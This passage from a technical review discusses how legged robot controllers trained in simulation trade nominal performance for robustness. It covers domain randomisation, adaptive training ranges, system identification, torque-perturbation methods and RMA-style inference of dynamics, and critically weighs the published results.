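The idea that randomisation trades peak performance for robustness comes largely from two early studies of four-legged robots. Tan and colleagues tested their Minitaur controllers in simulated environments that varied one parameter at a time across ten values. The controllers trained with randomisation had a lower average return, but their returns varied less. A controller trained without randomisation did better at the inertia it had trained on, but its return could drop a lot when the inertia changed.

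On the robot, however, randomisation helped. Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers for each design and ran the best three on the hardware, three times each. With randomisation and a small set of sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Good results also needed an accurate simulator. Random pushes during training did not make up for errors as large as leaving out a realistic motor model and the delay between sensing and acting. Controllers trained that way did well in simulation and badly on the robot.

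Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with the Laikago, another quadruped. They trained a trotting policy without randomisation, yet the real robot stayed upright with 10 kg of extra load and with 16 ms of added delay. Randomising mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay together lowered the robot's top speed in ordinary use from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on hardware. Tan and colleagues had measured such a loss only in simulation.

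Randomisation can make a policy more robust to one disturbance but less robust to others. Xie and colleagues also trained pacing policies without an estimate of the body's velocity. Randomisation raised the delay these policies tolerated from 12 to 38 ms, but lowered the load they could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the sideways push they could survive from 22 to 13 newtons. The real robot's delay was under 4 ms, so the policies did not need the extra tolerance. All of them failed on the robot, with or without randomisation, because they lacked the velocity estimate. The numbers come from three policies per setting and vary a good deal between them.

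Xie and colleagues recommend randomising only the parameters that matter. When they randomised delay alone, up to 20 ms, the longest delay the policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 ms. Their advice partly reconciles the two studies. The Minitaur's delay was typically 15 to 19 ms, several times the Laikago's, so delay was a serious problem on the Minitaur but mattered little on the Laikago.

Later work, including the TOCABI test and the findings of Xiao and colleagues, has confirmed that very wide randomisation ranges reduce performance. The loss is not universal, however. The bicycle robot's policies performed about the same in simulation with and without randomisation, and those without it were slightly slower. More parameters can also matter than the Laikago results suggested. Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025), in *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, trained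 single policies for quadrupeds weighing 12 to 50 kg. Policies whose joint stiffness and damping followed a fixed rule based on body mass failed in simulation or on the 50 kg ANYmal, while policies trained over wide ranges of both walked safely.

### Letting training set the range

Several methods adjust the range while the policy learns. Rytz and colleagues control the width with one number, which starts at 10% of the full range. After every 40 seconds of simulated walking, the algorithm measures the share of time that the robots move adequately when commanded to walk, and the share that they stand still when commanded to stop. It widens the range by one percentage point if the first share exceeds 65% and the second exceeds 55%, and narrows it by one point if the first falls below 55% or the second falls below 40%. The method also favours robot designs that are hard but manageable for the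 policy.

In simulation, adjusting the range during training mostly gave more robust policies than sampling the full range from the start. On the real ANYmal, both versions had a forward tracking error of 0.095 m/s. With a 13 kg load, the error was 0.104 m/s for the adaptive version and 0.107 m/s for the fixed one. The gain from adjusting the range was therefore too small to appear in ordinary walking on this robot.

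An older approach learns the distribution itself. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, began with a deliberately excessive range $p$ that included impossible robots, and learned a second distribution $p_\phi$ from which to draw the training settings. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[J(\pi, c)\,\log p_\phi(c)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\phi)$$

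The first term moves probability towards settings where the policy scores well. The second measures how far $p_\phi$ is from $p$ and stops $p_\phi$ from collapsing onto a few easy settings. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For a fixed policy, with returns scaled so that $J + \alpha$ is never negative, the best $p_\phi$ is proportional to $p \times (J + \alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a setting with a return of 1 is drawn five times as often as one with a return of 0, if both are equally likely under $p$.

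For the simulated one-legged Hopper, the method narrowed the range of torso sizes from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between about 0 and 0.09, and seven repetitions ended at nearly the same upper limit. But the method keeps any setting the policy can solve in simulation, including unrealistic ones, so the learned range for friction still reached −3, which is impossible for a real floor.

Entropy-maximising randomisation looks for the most spread-out distribution of simulator parameters that keeps the policy's success rate above a chosen minimum. For a uniform range, entropy is the logarithm of the width, so the method widens the range until the success rate falls to that minimum. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of a width.

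*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds the ability to undo a step. It divides the physical parameters into seven groups: motors, mass, pushes, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting pose. It then trains in phases.

1. The algorithm picks one group and proposes a wider range for it, while the other groups keep the ranges that the policy has already mastered.
2. The policy trains on the new range.
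3. The algorithm tests the result twice. On the new range, episodes must last at least 85% of their full length on average and the tracking error must stay below 0.5. On the old ranges, the error may rise by at most 5% and the return may fall by at most 5%.
4. If the policy passes, the algorithm commits the range and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy and the training state. If it fails, the algorithm restores the last checkpoint and later retries a range 40% of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one.

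For example, if the policy has mastered robots of twice the normal mass but fails at three times, the next attempt is at 2.4 times. The mass range starts at 90% to 110% of normal and can widen to at most 40% to 500%.

This procedure is meant to help because PPO learns only from the current policy's data. If a new range makes every robot fall at once, the data contain almost no examples of recovery. Bai and colleagues tested this by training on the final wide ranges from the start and, separately, by removing the rollback. Both versions ended with short episodes and low success. With the full method, the policy failed on one motor range after about 4,500 iterations but later progressed through intermediate steps to a much wider one. Some of the damage from wide randomisation is therefore a training failure that introducing the ranges in a better order can prevent.

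The test on the old ranges also helped predict whether the mastered range would grow. Bai and colleagues examined about 1,500 phases from 65 training runs. The mastered range went on to grow after 86% of the phases that passed every test, compared with only 56% of those in which the robots stayed up and tracked well on the new range but had got worse on the old one.

For the final comparison they shifted all seven groups beyond realistic limits at once and counted an episode as a success if the robot lasted 95% of the time and kept its tracking error below 0.4:

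| Training | Success, all seven groups shifted | Success, ground contact only |
|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups | 36.8% | 94.5% |
| HORIZON, all seven groups | 28.1% | 98.5% |
| Active Domain Randomization | 14.7% | 54.7% |

An earlier method, Active Domain Randomization, looks for simulator settings that make the policy behave differently than it does in a reference simulator. GRAM scored 22.7% on the combined test, but Bai and colleagues adapted it to their set-up without exhaustively tuning it.

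The four groups are motors, mass, pushes and centre of mass. Training on fewer groups gave better results under the combined shift, and Bai and colleagues think this is because training on everything dilutes the useful experience. But they used the same combined test to help choose the four groups. In a later check, the four-group policy did better on seven of ten new combinations, although four of those ten were the chosen groups, alone or with one more added. On the other six, which had played no part in the choice, each policy did better on three and the average difference was close to zero. The evidence for these particular four groups is therefore weak, and weaker than the evidence for widening in steps.

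Bai and colleagues report survival under extreme conditions but do not compare speed or accuracy on an ordinary robot. The 5% tolerance does not keep the total increase in error to 5%, because it applies to the latest checkpoint and not to the original policy. Ten commits that each raised the error by the full 5% would raise it by 63% in total. HORIZON shows how to reach a wide range without breaking the training, but a designer who needs precision still has to decide when to stop widening it.

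### Measuring the robot first

The alternative is to reduce the simulator's error directly. System identification does this by estimating the real robot's physical parameters from recorded motion and using them in the simulator. A narrower randomisation range can then cover the remaining error.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, estimate the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's body, together with the limits of its motors. They record the real robot as it walks and cut the recording into short clips. For each candidate set of parameters $\theta$, the simulator starts from the first state of every clip and replays the recorded actions. The best candidate minimises

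$$\sum_{\text{clips}} \sum_{t} \left\| x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} - x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1}(\theta) \right\|^2 + \left\| \theta - \theta_0 \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the robot's state and $\theta_0$ the initial guess. Both terms carry weights, left out here. The second keeps the estimate from drifting far from the guess when the data say little. The simulator tries many candidates in parallel and concentrates the next round near the best ones.

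The motor model matters most for fast movements. A real motor delivers less torque than the controller asks for when the demand is high, and Sobanbabu and colleagues represent this as

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa \tanh\left(\tau_{\text{PD}} / \kappa\right)$$

With $\kappa = 30$ newton-metres, a torque command of 10 newton-metres yields 9.6, but a command of 30 yields only 22.8. A policy trained with ideal motors would fall short in the jumps that need full power.

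Recordings of ordinary walking may not be enough to estimate every parameter. Data from a robot standing still, for example, can be used to estimate its weight but reveal almost nothing about its rotational inertia. After a first estimate, the method searches for a sequence of commands to an existing walking policy that makes the robot's motion as sensitive as possible to the unknown parameters. It then records the robot again and refines the estimate. Using an existing policy avoids the erratic movements that a policy trained only to gather information can produce.

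Sobanbabu and colleagues tested the result on a Unitree Go2 with a 4.7 kg payload, about a third of its weight, and on the humanoid Unitree G1. The tasks included precise jumps and velocity tracking, without outside correction of the robot's position. The method outperformed the baselines by 42% to 63%. These tasks reward precision, and the payload on the robot was the one the method had identified, so the comparison favours identification. It does not show how the controller would perform without the payload.

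Other methods collect the data differently. PACE, the method in *Towards bridging the gap*, estimates joint and motor parameters while the robot hangs in the air, so errors in the contact model don't affect the estimates. The resulting policies are then tested on the ground. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trains a policy to move in ways that reveal the parameters of the robot's body and to predict those parameters. It recovered many of them accurately on four types of robot.

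Identification and randomisation work well together. In a set of lecture notes, Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics first and then randomising over plausible values of whatever remains uncertain, including the links between parameters. The notes include no measurements to support this advice, but Tan and colleagues had already worked this way in 2018. They took a Minitaur apart, weighed its pieces and measured its delays before choosing the ranges. They varied mass by only 20% because they had weighed it, and inertia by 50% because they had estimated it from the shapes of the parts. In the lopsided caution example, the nominal loss is proportional to the square of the range's width. If the same holds here, measuring the inertia well enough to cut its range from 50% to 10% would reduce its share of the loss by a factor of 25.

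Measurement can narrow the range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the inertia of an unloaded robot, but it cannot remove the variation in payload, floor and battery voltage, which change from one hour to the next. A delivery robot's load will still vary by several kilograms however carefully its makers weighed the empty machine.

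## Keeping nominal behaviour while training on disturbed dynamics

Loads and floors change from hour to hour, so training has to include disturbed dynamics, but a policy trained on them tends to lose the gait it would have learned without them. Designers have tried two ways to preserve that gait. One is to train a policy without disturbances first and give its output to the robust policy as a reference. The other is to disturb only half of the simulated robots.

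### A reference gait as an input

Xiao and colleagues, who measured the drop in return caused by wide randomisation, developed LIT (Learning with Imagined Transition), a method of the first kind. It trains in two stages.

1. In a simulator with fixed dynamics, an "ideal" policy learns to walk. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next sensor readings from the present readings and action. It outputs a mean prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
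2. In a randomised simulator, a robust policy learns to walk. At each step the ideal policy suggests an action and the dynamics model predicts the readings that would follow under undisturbed dynamics. The robust policy receives both as extra inputs.

The robust policy gets no reward for copying the ideal policy's suggested action, so it can follow the ideal gait or depart from it. Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the suggested action directly to the robust policy's output. This sped up early learning, but training collapsed midway. They attribute the collapse to unreliable suggestions in states the ideal policy had never encountered.

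The dynamics model has the same weakness, since it has seen only undisturbed walking. When Xiao and colleagues disturbed the robot, $\sigma$ rose along with the actual prediction error. LIT therefore shrinks uncertain predictions:

$$o^{r}_{t+1} = \left(1 - \text{norm}(\sigma)\right)\mu$$

Here $\text{norm}(\sigma)$ is the standard deviation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A predicted joint velocity of 2 rad/s enters the policy as 2 when the model is most certain and as 0.5 when $\text{norm}(\sigma)$ is 0.75. The policy receives the suggested action unscaled. The scaling made little difference to learning speed or to performance within the training range, but it helped with heavy loads outside that range.

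The baseline for comparison was HIMLoco, a controller that infers its surroundings from the robot's own response and on which LIT is built. The table gives the squared velocity error in simulation over 1,000 trials:

| Terrain | Linear error, baseline | Linear error, LIT | Turning error, baseline | Turning error, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slopes | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Rough slopes | 0.387 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.130 |
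| Stairs | 2.371 | 0.992 | 0.515 | 0.552 |
| Discrete obstacles | 1.955 | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.099 |

LIT cut the linear error by 29% on smooth slopes and by 58% on rough slopes and stairs, but its turning error on stairs was 7% higher. The last row is suspect because LIT's two figures for discrete obstacles are identical to its figures for smooth slopes, while the baseline's are far higher. This may be a copying error, so the apparent 94% reduction on obstacles is not reliable evidence.

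Xiao and colleagues trained controllers for the Unitree A1 robot with payloads of −1 to 2 kg and tested them with up to 20 kg, more than the robot weighs. On slopes, the robot carried up to 9 kg without failing under every method. That load was not difficult despite being far outside the training range, at least in runs of 200 control steps (about four seconds at the usual rate). With heavier loads, the robot survived more often with LIT than with the baseline or the partial versions of LIT.

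The push test added a random horizontal velocity of up to 3 m/s in each direction to the robot's body, compared with up to 1 m/s in training. LIT survived over 300 more of the 2,000 pushes, a gain of over 15 percentage points. All methods did well within the training range. If the two directions were drawn independently and uniformly, only about one push in nine fell within that range, so the result mostly measures OOD robustness.

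On the real A1, LIT had a lower average error than the baseline over ten trials in each of five conditions: a flat floor, a 3 kg payload, a push from behind, a disturbance to one leg, and a lawn. The flat floor is the closest of these to a nominal test, but the comparison with the baseline doesn't show how close LIT comes to the ideal policy there, or how much nominal performance is still lost.

LIT cannot reduce the part of the loss that comes from not knowing the payload or friction. The ideal policy and the dynamics model compute their outputs from sensor readings that the robust policy already receives, so they add no information about the context. A large enough network could in principle learn the same outputs without them. The gain must therefore come from easier training, which means the loss that LIT recovers is removable. The baseline did not catch up in longer training runs, so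 the training difficulty is real for current algorithms.

### Randomised parameters as joint torques

The second approach needs a way to disturb half of the robots, and the TOCABI humanoid's designers chose to do it with extra joint torques. The argument in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* begins with the equation of motion in the simulator:

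$$M\ddot{q} + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{output}}$$

$M$ is the robot's inertia, $\ddot{q}$ the joint accelerations, $C$ the forces that arise from motion, $G$ gravity, $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ the effect of the ground and $\tau_{\text{output}}$ the torque that the motors deliver. Randomising the simulator's parameters changes each term. Write each as a nominal value, marked with a bar, plus a deviation, marked with a tilde. The delivered torque is likewise the requested torque $\tau_{\text{input}}$ plus a deviation $\tilde{\tau}_{\text{actuator}}$. Moving all the deviations to the right gives

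$$\bar{M}\ddot{q} + \bar{C} + \bar{G} + \bar{\tau}_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}$$

$$\tau_{\text{DR}} = \tilde{\tau}_{\text{actuator}} - \left(\tilde{M}\ddot{q} + \tilde{C} + \tilde{G} + \tilde{\tau}_{\text{contact}}\right)$$

The actuator term has the opposite sign in the published version, but this does not affect the argument. A robot with randomised parameters therefore moves exactly like the nominal robot with an extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ at its joints. For a walking robot, these joints include six virtual ones that describe how the body moves through space.

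Suppose a joint holds a link horizontally and a 2 kg load hangs 0.2 m along it. The load's weight exerts a torque of 3.9 newton-metres against the motor. If the joint also accelerates upwards at 10 rad/s², the load's inertia adds another 0.8, so $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ is −4.7 newton-metres. If the motor has only 90% of its nominal strength and the controller requests 20 newton-metres, the shortfall adds another −2. These amounts change with the robot's pose, acceleration and requested torque.

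Domain randomisation can produce only the torques that the simulator's own formulas allow, a limit that direct torque injection removes. For example, a simulator with rigid joints has no setting that makes them flex, and many simulators do not let the designer change the softness of the ground during training.

### Random torques and constant offsets

The simplest version, random force injection, applies random disturbances regardless of what the robot is doing. It was first used on robot arms. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) adapted it to quadrupeds in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* and encountered the trade-off. Random forces above about 5 newtons on the body of the ANYmal, or torques above 3 newton-metres, led the policy to pronk, or bounce on all four legs at once. Five newtons is only about 2% of the weight of the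 27 kg body. The gait resisted pushes but wasted energy, so they disturbed only the joints.

Training used two kinds of disturbance. A random torque, redrawn at every low-level control step, makes a joint respond sooner or later than expected, much as delay, friction or inertia would. A constant torque offset, drawn once per episode, shifts the angle at which the joint settles, much as a payload would. On the A1, whose joint stiffness was 15 newton-metres per radian, an offset of 1.5 newton-metres moves an otherwise unloaded joint by 0.1 radian.

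Their best scheme, ERFI-50, gives half of the simulated robots the changing torques and the other half the constant offsets, so every robot is disturbed. In simulated stair climbing with body masses from 22 to 65 kg, ERFI-50 had on average a 53% better success rate than changing torques alone. It came close to, and sometimes beat, extensive domain randomisation combined with a learned motor model. The test measured only whether the robot climbed without falling, so it does not show how much training with disturbances reduced speed or accuracy.

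In *HiLo*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025) applied the same half-and-half scheme, plus a random delay, to the GR1 humanoid and transferred the policy to the real robot. The disturbance torques were at most 10% of each motor's limit. In simulation, the policy withstood moderate changes in mass, motor settings and external force, while a policy trained with full domain randomisation also withstood large ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that training with stronger disturbances makes the policy's actions less smooth and so harder for real motors to follow.

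### Randomly drawn networks on TOCABI

The TOCABI method makes the torque depend on the robot's state. At the start of each episode, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights, which are never trained. At every step, the network maps the robot's simulated state to a disturbance of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint and up to 80 newtons on the body. Each episode therefore exposes the policy to a different pattern of physics errors that stays consistent within the episode.

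The networks have no constant terms, so a zero input always produces zero disturbance. This encodes an assumption that the simulator is most accurate when the robot is at rest in its default pose and out of contact with the ground.

Only half of the 4,096 simulated robots receive a disturbance, which the designers say is necessary for learning a proper gait. The other half still have a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds, so their dynamics are close to nominal but not identical. In the caution example, replacing half of the heavy loads in training with light ones raises the light-load return from 0 to 0.75. A policy that can recognise its load need not compromise between heavy and light loads. The TOCABI policy has some means of recognising its conditions, because part of its network summarises recent motion and learns to reconstruct the hidden state, including the disturbance.

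The main comparison is with domain randomisation (DR) and with a version of random force injection (RFI). The designers first tested all three under nominal parameters in MuJoCo. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking errors:

| Command | DR | RFI | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 0.8 m/s | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Backward, 0.5 m/s | 0.330 | 0.236 | 0.141 |
| Sideways, 0.4 m/s | 0.323 | 0.268 | 0.228 |
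| Turning, 0.5 rad/s | 0.193 | 0.258 | 0.203 |

The random networks gave the lowest error in three of the four directions and were slightly worse than domain randomisation at turning. The designers conclude that robustness did not reduce nominal performance. The table supports only the narrower claim that the new method's nominal performance was no worse overall than that of two other robust methods. None of the three was trained only on undisturbed dynamics, so the table does not show how much nominal performance, if any, robust training loses.

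The second test ran 2,048 simulated robots per method for 20 seconds at a commanded 0.4 m/s, first with the DR baseline's training ranges and then with wider ones:

| Training | Success, DR's training ranges | Success, wider ranges | Failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 94.1% | 89.5% | 120 → 216 |
| RFI | 82.3% | 77.9% | 362 → 452 |
| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 6 → 33 |

The first column measures in-distribution performance only for domain randomisation, because the other two methods never trained on varied masses or friction. This makes the new method's 99.7% more impressive.

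The widened ranges are a mild OOD test. Most grew by 10%. The mass multiple, for example, went from 0.6–1.4 to 0.56–1.44, and the longest delay from 10 to 11 milliseconds. A value drawn uniformly from such a range has a one-in-eleven chance of falling outside the old one, so with eight such parameters, almost half of the test robots would still be inside every training range. Friction and the joint controller's gains may have changed by more, but the published friction ranges disagree. The new method lost the fewest percentage points, but its failures rose more than fivefold, while those of domain randomisation less than doubled. Its small drop is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform much further outside the training ranges.

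Two harder tests in MuJoCo used physics that none of the methods had trained on. In the first, a spring of 250 newton-metres per radian pulled each joint towards its starting angle. The spring's torque exceeds the 50 newton-metre training limit once the joint has moved more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Under a 0.8 m/s command, the new method, which uses random networks, averaged 0.36 m/s, compared with 0.83 m/s without the springs. With the springs, RFI averaged 0.06 m/s and domain randomisation 0.00 m/s.

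The second test combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet for 60 seconds. All three domain-randomised policies fell within six seconds, and two of the three RFI policies fell later. All three policies with random networks stayed up and averaged 0.47 m/s.

On the real TOCABI, all three methods walked across the laboratory floor with similar accuracy. The new method was slightly more accurate forwards and sideways, and domain randomisation was more accurate at turning. The designers then fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, put extra batteries on the body and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every domain-randomised policy fell. Some RFI policies crossed and others fell or veered badly, while all the new method's policies crossed. Each method had only three policies, and three successes out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate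 as low as 37%.

The comparison also leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Domain randomisation disturbed every robot and the new method only half, so the two differ in the kind of disturbance and the share of undisturbed training. The RFI baseline also disturbed only half of the robots, which suggests that the share alone does not explain the gain. But in ERFI-50 the other half receives constant offsets, which the TOCABI version replaced with a random motor strength. Since Campanaro and colleagues found the offsets important for coping with extra mass, this change may have weakened the baseline.

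### Whether the trade-off has gone

The trade-off between nominal performance and robustness applies only to Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot improve on one without getting worse on the other. Any other policy can be improved on both, so beating a baseline in both nominal and disturbed conditions does not show that the trade-off is absent.

The TOCABI results suggest that the domain-randomised baseline fell well short of the best average-case policy. It failed on 5.9% of robots drawn from its own training ranges, while policies that had never trained on those ranges failed on 0.3%. No policy can have a higher average return over the training ranges than the best average-case policy, so this gap is strong evidence that the baseline was poorly optimised. It is not proof, because success rate and return are different measures.

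*PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the identification method of the same name) also improves on HIMLoco, the baseline that LIT improved on, but in a different way. Much like the TOCABI derivation, it treats payload, shifted weight and weak motors as a single joint torque. It estimates this torque on the robot and subtracts the estimate from the torque that the PD controller requests, instead of training the policy to tolerate the disturbance. The policy also receives the estimate as an input. The estimate closes about 63% of the gap to a constant disturbance in one second. If the motors have torque to spare, cancelling the disturbance brings the robot closer to its nominal dynamics, so the policy can be less conservative.

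The method's average tracking error was 18.1% lower than HIMLoco's in simulation tests with payloads of up to 11 kg, shifts in the centre of mass and motors at 80% strength. Training had covered payloads only up to 3 kg. All eleven test conditions included a disturbance, so the comparison does not show whether nominal accuracy changed. On the real Lite3 robot, which weighs 11.6 kg, the method carried 11.5 kg, compared with 7.5 kg for a baseline without the estimate. On large rocks, however, the full method succeeded in three of five trials, while a version that subtracted the estimate but did not give it to the policy succeeded in four of five.

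If these methods still trade nominal performance for robustness, nominal performance should suffer as the designer increases the training disturbance. Zhang and colleagues expect the actions to become jerkier. The TOCABI experiments used a single setting of 50 newton-metres and 80 newtons, so they don't show how the trade-off changes with disturbance strength. Training the same policy at several strengths, and comparing each version with a specialist trained without disturbances, would show how much nominal accuracy is lost for the last gains in robustness.

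## Inferring the dynamics from recent motion

Part of the TOCABI policy's network learns to estimate the robot's hidden conditions from its recent motion. Contextual reinforcement learning bases the whole controller on such an estimate.

### Teacher-student training

Queeney and colleagues describe teacher-student training in two phases. The first uses privileged information, such as the true payload and friction, which only a simulator can supply. The second trains a controller to work without it.

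1. An encoder $f$ compresses the context $c$ into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z = f(c)$. The policy receives the robot's state together with $z$, and PPO trains the policy and the encoder to earn reward across the ID range. The result is the teacher.
2. An adaptation module $\phi$ learns to produce the same vector from the history $h_t$, which holds the states and actions of the last $H$ steps. The student is the same policy running on the estimate $\hat{z}_t = \phi(h_t)$ instead of $z$.

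The second phase is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides both the history and the right answer. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, c)} \left[\, \| f(c) - \phi(h_t) \|^2 \,\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a walk that the student takes in context $c$.

The best-known version is Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) ran on the 12 kg Unitree A1. Their encoder turns 17 numbers describing the payload, motors, friction and terrain height into a latent vector of 8 numbers, which the adaptation module estimates from a history of 50 steps, or half a second. The first training phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about a day on a desktop computer, and the second took 80 million steps and three hours. On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation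 module only 10 times, so the policy sometimes acts on an estimate a tenth of a second old.

If the teacher collected the training data for $\phi$ by walking with the true $z$, the data would contain only smooth walking, and $\phi$ would never be trained on the stumbles that its own errors cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore run the policy on the module's estimates from the start, even though these are random at first, and pair each history with the true $z$. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) still takes this approach, freezing the policy and training an encoder of the last 100 observations on walks by the student.

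### What recent motion reveals

The controller infers the dynamics from the difference between the commanded and actual movement. For example, a leg that sags more than usual indicates a load.

Other faults can produce the same sag. Suppose every part of one robot is 25% heavier than normal, and another robot has normal weight but motors that deliver 80% of their usual torque. If joint friction and torque limits are negligible, the two move identically on hard ground, since dividing the heavy robot's equation of motion by 1.25 gives the weak robot's. A controller therefore cannot distinguish them from any history of joint angles. This hardly matters for walking, because the same joint targets suit both. Kumar and colleagues make this argument for predicting a latent vector instead of the physical parameters. In their simulations, a version that predicted the parameters directly succeeded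 in 56.5% of episodes, compared with 73.5% for RMA.

Friction is harder to infer because a robot moves the same way on dry concrete and damp tile until a foot slips, yet its next step may depend on the difference. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) had to smooth the gradients of its contact model because the ordinary ones give too little information about friction. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted simulator parameters to recorded motion of a two-legged robot and obtained a friction coefficient of 0.89 for a floor whose true value was 0.25. A policy trained for the fitted value failed in every test segment. The same procedure worked for a 15 kg payload, where the policy completed 96% of segments.

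RMA detects a slippery floor after the robot starts to slip. When the real A1, with plastic on its feet, stepped onto an oily sheet, two components of $\hat{z}$ changed once the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the floor was slippery. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

The length of history needed depends on what the robot must infer. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a quadruped must walk with a joint that has lost power. Two observations gave much better results than one, and extending the history to seven added little. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimated the joint limits and trunk mass of a Unitree Go2. The estimation error kept falling until the history reached about 50 steps, but they used 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, to save computation. A failed joint may show up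 in the change from one reading to the next, whereas a mass estimate gains from averaging over a stride.

### What inference recovers in distribution

With a squared-error loss, a perfectly trained $\phi$ would output the average of $f(c)$ over the training contexts that could have produced the history. In the caution example, suppose the latent vector is the required caution $c$, so the policy sets $u = \hat{c}$. Its average return is then 1 minus the variance in $c$ that remains once the history is known. For a blind policy in a world with 90% light loads, the variance is the full 0.09 and the average return is 0.91. If recent motion narrows $c$ to a standard deviation of 0.1, the remaining variance is 0.01 and the average return is 0.99.

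Inference therefore removes the inherent part of the loss of in-distribution performance to the extent that motion reveals the context. When motion reveals nothing about a property, such as the friction of a floor on which the robot has not yet slipped, the estimate falls back to the training average and the robot behaves much like one trained by domain randomisation.

Kumar and colleagues measured the gain in simulation. The table gives averages over three policies and 1,000 episodes each:

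| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no context | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| RMA with the adaptation module off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Teacher with the true context | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA closed 80% of the gap in success rate between domain randomisation and the teacher, although the context changed about once a second. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, with payloads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, for example, so the figures mix in-distribution performance with mild extrapolation.

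Dai and colleagues tested the same idea on the TRON 1, a 19 kg biped with point feet. They trained over payloads from −1 to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, then tested with a 15 kg payload or friction of 0.25, both inside those ranges. With domain randomisation alone, the robot crouched so deeply that it walked on its knees, and they counted this as failure throughout. RMA, trained on the same ranges, completed 70% of segments with the payload and 95% on the slippery floor.

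RMA was still more conservative than a policy that Dai and colleagues adapted to each condition using about 30 minutes of data from that condition. The adapted policy completed 97% and 99% of segments, and its velocity error with the payload was 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.44 m/s for RMA. Inference thus recovered much, but not all, of what wide randomisation lost. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining loss came from slow or inexact estimates and how much from ordinary training difficulty. RMA's payload result also varied widely between its three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

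### Why the estimate can fail out of distribution

The loss is computed only on histories from training contexts, so training does not determine which vector $\phi$ outputs for any other history. It may output the vector for a familiar but wrong context, such as a 3 kg load when the robot carries 9 kg, or a vector that $f$ never produced and the policy never trained on. The policy has no input that marks the estimate as doubtful, so it relies on a bad estimate as much as on a good one. As a result, the adaptive policy in the caution example could do worse than either fixed policy. GRAM adds an uncertainty estimate to $\phi$ for this reason.

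*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* makes the related objection that these methods only select the best-fitting dynamics from the training range. Sometimes the best fit is good enough even outside that range. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads of at most 6 kg, yet the real A1 carried 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) strapped 10 kg, 23% of the robot's weight, to an ANYmal, though they had never simulated a payload of that size. The robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm and held its speed on flat ground.

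A load heavier than any in training requires more of the adjustment that the policy already makes for heavy loads, so an estimate stuck at the edge of the training range still shifts the policy's actions in the right direction. If every joint worked in training, the policy has learned no similar adjustment for a seized joint. This may be why the evidence on contextual methods is mixed. In the GRAM simulations, they did best inside the training range and much worse than adversarial training far outside it.

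### Other ways to train the estimate

Lee and colleagues, a year before RMA, trained the student to match both the teacher's latent vector and its action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\bar{a}_t - a_t\right)^2 + \left(\bar{l}_t - l_t\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ and $\bar{l}_t$ are the teacher's action and latent vector, and $a_t$ and $l_t$ are the student's. RMA keeps only the latent term, which is simpler but penalises every error in the latent vector equally, including errors that barely change the action.

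The weakness of both losses is that they train the student to copy a teacher that is never uncertain. In the lopsided version of the caution example, too little caution is penalized four times as heavily as too much. If the history leaves loads of $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ equally likely, averaging the teacher's choices gives $u = 0.5$ and an average return of 0.375. The best choice without knowing the load is $u = 0.8$, which returns 0.6 on average.

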